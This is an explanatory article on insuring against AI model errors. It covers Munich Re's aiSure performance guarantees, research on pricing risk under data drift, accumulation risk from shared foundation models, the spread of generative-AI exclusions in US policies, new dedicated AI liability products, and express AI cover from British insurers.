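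Test data also do not show how much each error will cost. The invented policy avoids this problem by paying a fixed $200, but real losses can differ enormously. *Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) reports that in breast cancer screening, a missed cancer that leads to litigation results in an average malpractice payment of nearly $1 million, while a false alarm costs about $1,200 in follow-up care. The paper's method for pricing AI liability relies on specialists' estimates of such costs where claims are scarce. It allows for a predictable decline in the AI's performance but assumes that the data do not change suddenly during the contract. The paper also finds that only retraining a degraded model, not changing the cutoff at which it raises an alarm, can undo the damage to its worst-case losses.

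### The team's research on changing data

Berger's team has worked on part of the drift problem. He co-wrote *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023) with researchers at Munich Re and Oxford, including Orfanoudaki. They estimate how often a model's numerical predictions, such as predictions of a battery's health, will miss by more than an agreed amount. They prove that their estimate of this failure rate is, on average, at least as high as the true rate, up to a factor of two for one version of the method. This is useful because an insurer loses money by underestimating risk.

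When the inputs change, the method gives more weight to test cases that resemble the new ones. Suppose that 1,500 of the 2,000 loan documents in the test were easy and produced 30 errors, while the other 500 were hard and produced 50. A new customer sends equal numbers of each. Hard documents are now twice as common as in the test, so each of their errors counts double, and each error on an easy document counts for two thirds. That makes 50 × 2 + 30 × ⅔, or 120 errors in 2,000. The insurer can therefore predict that the error rate will rise from 4% to 6% before the new customer has any errors.

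Singh and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data, where they knew the true failure rate. As they made the inputs less like the original ones, the unweighted methods began to understate the risk, while the weighted estimates on average did not. But the weighted estimates varied widely when the change was large, and the researchers assumed they knew the correct weights, which an insurer would have to estimate.

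The method also assumes that the relation between inputs and correct answers hasn't changed. If the mix of documents stayed the same but the error rate on hard ones rose from 10% to 18%, the overall rate would again be 6%, but the weighted estimate would still be 4%. Berger's second kind of claim involved a change in this relation. The study leaves arbitrary changes to future work and mentions finance and economics as fields where markets and customers' behaviour can shift abruptly. Munich Re also sells aiSure in these fields.

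A later study, *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025), by Lin, Li and colleagues including von Gablenz, extends the idea to language models. The researchers asked 16 older open models multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects. For each question, the method produced a set of answers meant to contain the correct one 90% of the time. The researchers set it up on one subject and tested it on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. With the standard method, several models missed the 90% target in more than half of the pairs. Weighting the questions by their similarity to the new subject raised the median share of sets containing the correct answer for every model, but made the sets somewhat larger.

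This supports the objection that good test results may not carry over to a new use, and offers a partial remedy. It requires a batch of questions from the new subject, so it would help an insurer more with assessing a new customer than with next year's changes. Lin and colleagues also say open-ended answers would need new scoring methods.

Agents, which carry out a series of actions by themselves, are harder still to test. Each action can change the situation for the next, so a fixed list of test cases may miss the circumstances that lead to a loss. When an audience member in Canada asked Berger about agents, he replied that "when AI has a real-world impact, it comes with real-world risk", and that companies would have to let AI make decisions to get the benefits. That is a reason to want insurance, but it does not explain how to price it. Under Munich Re's conditions, an agent that only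 processes refunds might be insurable, while a general office assistant probably would not be.

### What the client gets, and what Munich Re gains

Dedicated AI insurance doesn't cover every loss from AI errors. In the loan example, an error rate of 6% would cost the client $120,000 if each error cost $200. The insurer would pay $20,000, and the client would bear the rest. Berger says some policies pay from the first error, but for this model the premium would have to include at least $80,000 for the 400 expected errors. Such a policy is better suited to models that almost never fail. Under a policy with a threshold, the insurer pays nothing for a single disastrous mistake if the overall error rate stays below the threshold.

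Munich Re markets aiSure for "high frequency, low severity" errors that add up to a large loss. A big company can often absorb such losses, so the product should appeal most to small suppliers that want to reassure customers, or to firms that depend heavily on one model.

A version sold with the insurer Mosaic has an initial limit of 15 million euros or dollars (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*). It pays when a system misses an agreed accuracy target (The Royal Gazette, *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*). Outages, data breaches and negligent deployment still fall under cyber and tech errors and omissions insurance (Coverager, *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*). Buyers would need this product in addition to their existing policies.

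Berger has a commercial interest in recommending dedicated AI insurance. He told Computer Weekly that Munich Re saw it as "a strong growth area with a lot of potential". The company's sales material also goes further than his technical conditions allow. Munich Re tells suppliers that a guarantee can shorten sales negotiations, and asks why customers should run lengthy trials "when the outcome is insured". But a trial with the customer's own data is one of the best ways to find out whether test results will hold up in use, and skipping it would deprive the insurer of evidence it needs.

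Munich Re loses money if it sets its premiums too low, so it has a reason to examine models carefully. Von Gablenz has described premiums as a form of "soft regulation" that signals a model's quality, according to Munich Re's *Generating content with AI*. The same page reports that failure rates and data drift are technically challenging to quantify, and that some insurers remain cautious about covering US mortgage lenders against errors in AI credit screening.

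Insurers also have to worry about who buys the cover. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, more than 90% of businesses said they needed insurance against AI risks. Companies that had already experienced serious AI incidents tended to be more interested. If these companies know about problems that their test results do not reveal, an insurer that relies on those results will charge them too little.

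## How the market has responded: exclusions, express cover and continued silence

When Berger spoke to the Canadian conference in September 2025, some insurers were excluding AI and others were launching dedicated products. Both groups have grown since, but a year later most insurers had still done neither, according to *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026).

### One fault, thousands of claims

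The main argument for excluding AI is that losses could accumulate across many customers. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon made this argument to the Financial Times, and Leung and colleagues build on his remarks. He said an insurer may be able to absorb a very large loss at one customer, but cannot readily price an AI provider's mistake that becomes "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" across many. A few companies supply the foundation models that most businesses use, so a flawed update to one model could bring claims from thousands of policyholders at once.

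Some invented figures show why this worries insurers. An insurer has sold 1,000 policies, each with a $1 million limit and a 1% chance per year of a loss that uses up the limit. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 600.

Now suppose that all 1,000 customers rely on the same model, which has a 1% chance per year of a failure that hits every one of them. The insurer still pays $10 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. If it has to hold $1 billion of capital for the bad year, and its investors want an 8% return, the capital costs $80 million a year. The premium it needs per customer rises from a little over $10,000 to about $90,000. Leung and colleagues likewise conclude that a premium high enough to cover the worst case would be more than customers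 would plausibly pay.

The example is extreme, because companies use the same model for different tasks, and a flaw that produces false legal citations may not affect a sales forecast. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, describes the risk of accumulation as currently low or manageable through exclusions. According to the paper, this is likely to change quickly as companies come to depend on a few providers.

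As another reason for caution, Lyons describes an AI vision system that passes thousands of defective units before anyone at the factory notices. The loss could be serious, but it would fall on one policyholder, and the policy limit caps what the insurer pays.

Berger shares the worry about many companies relying on the same models. He told Willard that if a foundation model tends to reproduce copyrighted material, applications built on it will inherit the problem. Urosevic reports that in Canada he compared this kind of accumulation to natural catastrophes and cyberattacks. The comparison helps explain why he does not want insurers simply to exclude AI. Insurers sell hurricane cover even though one storm can damage thousands of houses, because they can count the houses they insure on each stretch of coast and stop when they have enough. An insurer with silent AI exposure cannot do this,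 but if it sold AI cover separately, it could ask customers which models they use and limit its exposure to each one.

Leung and colleagues doubt that the tools insurers use for storms will transfer easily to AI. A model failure has no obvious scale of severity, whereas a storm comes from outside and has a measurable strength. Model failures also have no geographical limits, so an insurer cannot spread the risk across regions, as it does with storms by balancing coastal customers with inland ones.

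Separate policies would therefore shift much of the problem to customers. In the invented example, an insurer willing to lose $50 million to any one model could sell 50 of the policies and turn away the other 950 customers, or it could cut everybody's limit to $50,000. Either way, the insurer would be safer because it had measured its exposure, but the customers would bear $950 million of the loss themselves.

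Munich Re's product has similar safeguards. Leung and colleagues infer from its public materials that limits on each guarantee, prices that rise with usage and regular reporting help to contain accumulation. Berger's team has proposed a right to pause cover when a foundation model deteriorates, which could work like an exclusion for the event that affects everybody.

Some of the risk could also become concentrated again with a reinsurer. Munich Re sells aiSure, supports Mosaic's version of it, and takes part in an insurance programme for Google Cloud customers. It also owns the US insurer HSB, which sells its own AI policy. One model failure could lead to claims under all of these. Leung and colleagues discuss wider ways to share such losses, including reinsurance pools and a government guarantee like the US one for terrorism. They expect these to come late, if at all, because no AI failure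 has yet been large enough to force action.

### What the exclusions remove

Verisk, which owns ISO, offers insurers three optional exclusions for generative AI (Carrier Management, 2026). The broadest, CG 40 47, applies to bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. CG 40 48 applies only to personal and advertising injury, so an insurer could refuse to cover the plumber's copyright dispute but still pay if an AI error hurt one of his customers. CG 35 08 is for separate policies that cover products and completed work.

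The US agents' association Big "I" reproduces Verisk's definition of generative AI in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The definition covers machine-learning systems, trained on data, that can "create content or responses". Chatbots and image generators clearly fit. An insurer might argue that a model that scores loan applications also fits, since a score is a kind of response.

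The words "arising out of" could extend the exclusions further. US courts often read this phrase as requiring only a loose causal link, although they also tend to interpret exclusions narrowly. Suppose a builder asks a chatbot how many brackets a balcony needs, gets a number that is too low, and does the rest of the job without AI. The balcony later collapses and injures a guest. The injury arguably arose out of the chatbot's answer, so an insurer that had attached CG 40 47 could refuse to pay. The insurer would not have this argument if the builder had used the chatbot only to write the invoice.

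W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, introduced a much broader "absolute" exclusion in 2025 for D&O, errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. It removes cover for claims over any "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity", generative or not. Since an allegation is enough, the insurer could refuse to defend even a groundless claim. The policyholder need not have used AI either, as the exclusion reportedly extends to failing to notice that somebody else's material came from AI. The accountant who passed on bad tax advice from an AI system would have no cover under a policy with this exclusion.

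Accumulation, the risk of thousands of simultaneous claims, does not justify exclusions this wide, because they also apply to isolated mistakes like the builder's. An insurer worried about accumulation could exclude or cap only the losses from a failure at a major AI provider. Leung and colleagues consider this a likely next step. Broad exclusions are simpler to apply, because the insurer does not have to prove that the same fault harmed other companies, but they remove cover for many ordinary accidents.

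Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, defended them in a Claims Journal article that Carrier Management republished, saying that without exclusions insurers "might just walk away from the risk". An insurer that could not exclude AI might refuse to insure the builder at all. This argument is reasonable while insurers have few claims to learn from, but it weakens as they learn to price the risk. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, adds that companies can avoid most of these losses through good governance. On that view, the builder's insurer would do better to require an engineer's check than to exclude the balcony.

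Insurers have filed exclusions quickly. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. By April, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use Verisk's forms or their own equivalents, according to Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. Chubb's filing is in tension with its guide from the same month, which presented AI as a multiplier of perils that companies already insure.

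These records do not show how many customers have lost cover. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but does not attach it to any policy, and an insurer that files in many states can create many records. The filing data therefore do not support the headline about "thousands" of policies. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Claims Journal for the same article that it might not be known how widely insurers were using the exclusions until renewals came in. She also said no leading case had yet shown how courts would interpret them.

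### The cover on sale

Mosaic announced its $15 million version of aiSure for AI vendors in February 2026 (Souter, 2026, *Mosaic teams with Munich Re on AI coverage*). HSB followed in March with AI liability insurance for small firms.

Three younger companies sell liability policies that others underwrite, including syndicates at Lloyd's. Armilla launched its policy in April 2025 and raised the limit to $25 million in January 2026. It advertises cover for model errors and failures by AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) emerged in July 2025 and offers up to $50 million for losses such as those caused when agents hallucinate, infringe copyright or leak data. It ties the cover to an audit of the agent. Testudo began underwriting in January 2026.

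Testudo's policy closely matches the cover that CG 40 47 removes. According to Big "I", the liabilities it insures include injury, property damage, defamation and copyright infringement, as well as financial losses that AI errors cause to others. The builder could use it to replace the cover he lost for the balcony.

Testudo planned at launch to turn away AI developers and vendors, such as a company that supplies a chatbot, reasoning that tech errors and omissions insurance already covers them. That reasoning is weak for physical harm, which those policies typically exclude. A liability policy also would not help a bank that overvalues homes, which would still need performance cover.

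### The contrast between Britain and the United States

In autumn 2026 several British insurers began to mention AI explicitly in their existing policies. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* (1 October) contrasts their move towards express cover with US insurers' continued focus on exclusions.

On 17 September, the London-based specialist insurer Beazley confirmed express AI cover in its cyber and tech errors and omissions policies. Business Quarter's *Beazley expands cyber cover for AI failures* (2026) describes provisions for allegations that a company's use of AI broke regulations and for income lost when a company has to shut down an AI system. The second provision could help with one of the gaps Berger's team had identified, where a carmaker halts production to retrain a failing model, if the policy covers shutdowns caused by poor accuracy.

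Beazley's own announcement, in Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026), more modestly presents the wording as addressing AI risks "already covered within existing cyber cover". If so, customers have gained certainty but little new protection. That certainty is still useful, because an insurer will find it harder to deny that it meant to cover a risk named in its policy.

In the same month, CFC, another London insurer, added AI wording to the cyber section of its policies for financial institutions. Recamara (2026) reports in *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy* that CFC also extended express AI cover to its intellectual property policy, the latest step in a programme it announced in June.

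The contrast partly reflects different types of insurance. The British additions are mostly to cyber, technology and intellectual property policies, while most of the US filings concern general liability and related policies. A company could have both Beazley's cyber policy and a US general liability policy with CG 40 47 without the two insurers contradicting each other. British insurers also sell to US customers, and Lloyd's syndicates back some of the dedicated products there. Not all US insurers are excluding AI. Coalition, a cyber insurer, included it in its basic policy from 2025.

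### A study of 55 threats and 26 insurance products

Leung and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to map the market. They listed 55 ways in which AI can cause a loss, from hallucination to deepfake fraud, and compared them with 26 insurance items: 14 AI products or endorsements, six existing types of policy and six sets of exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people independently judged whether the insurer expressly covered the threat, was silent on it, excluded it or took no public position. They used language models to find sources and check consistency, but made the final decisions themselves.

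They found a position in 461 combinations. Of these, 243 (52.7%) were express cover, 127 (27.5%) were silent and 91 (19.7%) were exclusions.

These percentages depend heavily on the choice of products, and 14 of the 26 were AI products, so they do not mean that insurers expressly cover half of all AI risk. AIUC's policy alone accounts for 44 of the 243 cases of express cover. Any US insurer that uses ISO forms can adopt Verisk's exclusions, but they add only three to the count of exclusions, because the researchers counted only the threats that the public wording directly captured. The study does not weight products by how many companies have bought them.

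The researchers also relied on public marketing and counted a threat as covered if the insurer's product page named it. They acknowledge that contracts may be narrower and call their figure for express cover an upper bound. Their results are better evidence of what insurers want customers to believe is covered than of what insurers would pay.

In a companion paper, they compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, but none of the incidents involved it. Only three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Incident records probably understate drift, because a company whose model slowly gets worse has little reason to tell the public, and Berger has described a claim of roughly this kind. Munich Re and its rivals could also be insuring a problem that rarely occurs.

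### Demand, and the forecast from Berger's team

The Geneva Association surveyed 600 businesses in the US, China, Japan, Germany, France and Britain. Demand for AI cover was strongest in the US and China, among medium-to-large companies, and in technology and finance. The exclusions may affect different companies, since 3,955 of the 4,078 filing records involved types of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly buy.

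Respondents who said they were willing to pay did not have to spend any money or accept a policy's actual conditions, so they may not go on to buy one. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to help underwriters price AI risk, said in November 2026 that most companies had not bought AI policies, and that many had lost cover anyway (Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Many may not know that they need to buy anything. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, warned brokers in the same month that most of their clients had not checked their policies.

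In 2024, Berger's team forecast that insurers would introduce AI exclusions and that a separate market would follow, as with cyber. The filings support the first part, at least for the US, but the second is only partly right. Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018, and Armilla launched three months before ISO published its exclusions in July 2025, so those exclusions did not lead to either product. Testudo fits the forecast better because it designed its policy with the exclusions in mind. But Munich Re's *Client Seminars* still described express cover as "sparse" in 2026.

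Policies have also stayed silent on AI for longer than some expected. Testudo's co-founder George Lewin-Smith predicted that 95% of insurers would use Verisk's exclusions immediately, but most were still silent on AI in September 2026. Berger's prediction in Canada of a mixture of existing cover, exclusions and separate policies has been more accurate, since all three existed a year later.

There are reasons to doubt that the remedy for silent cyber will work again for AI. Lloyd's ordered its underwriters to exclude or expressly cover cyber losses, whereas Verisk's AI exclusions are optional. Leung and colleagues suggest that regulators set standards for disclosing whether a policy covers AI, but insurers can meanwhile stay silent. When ISO addressed cyber risk in general liability policies, companies could buy separate cyber insurance. For generative AI, Trades Coverage found no "admitted"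 replacement, meaning a policy from an insurer that the state has licensed and whose forms it regulates. That finding seems to conflict with HSB's launch of a policy for small firms five months earlier, unless HSB sells it outside the admitted market. Trades Coverage sells insurance to contractors and has an interest in drawing attention to the gap.

Exclusions face a deeper difficulty because AI is becoming part of almost all work. Cyber exclusions mainly removed cover for attacks and computer failures, and left ordinary accidents covered. If most builders consult a chatbot at some point, an exclusion for losses "arising out of" generative AI could remove cover for many ordinary accidents too. McMullin points out that such exclusions would make policies less attractive, so competition may discourage insurers from using them.

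If competition doesn't restrain AI exclusions, separate AI insurance will have to duplicate much of the cover that companies already have. The law firm Fenwick warns in *The End of 'Silent AI'?* that insurers are narrowing cyber, technology, D&O and employment policies independently of one another, which could leave a company with several policies and no complete cover. Even if the builder had bought both general liability and AI insurance, his general liability insurer could blame the balcony's collapse on the chatbot's answer, while his AI insurer could blame the way he fixed the brackets.
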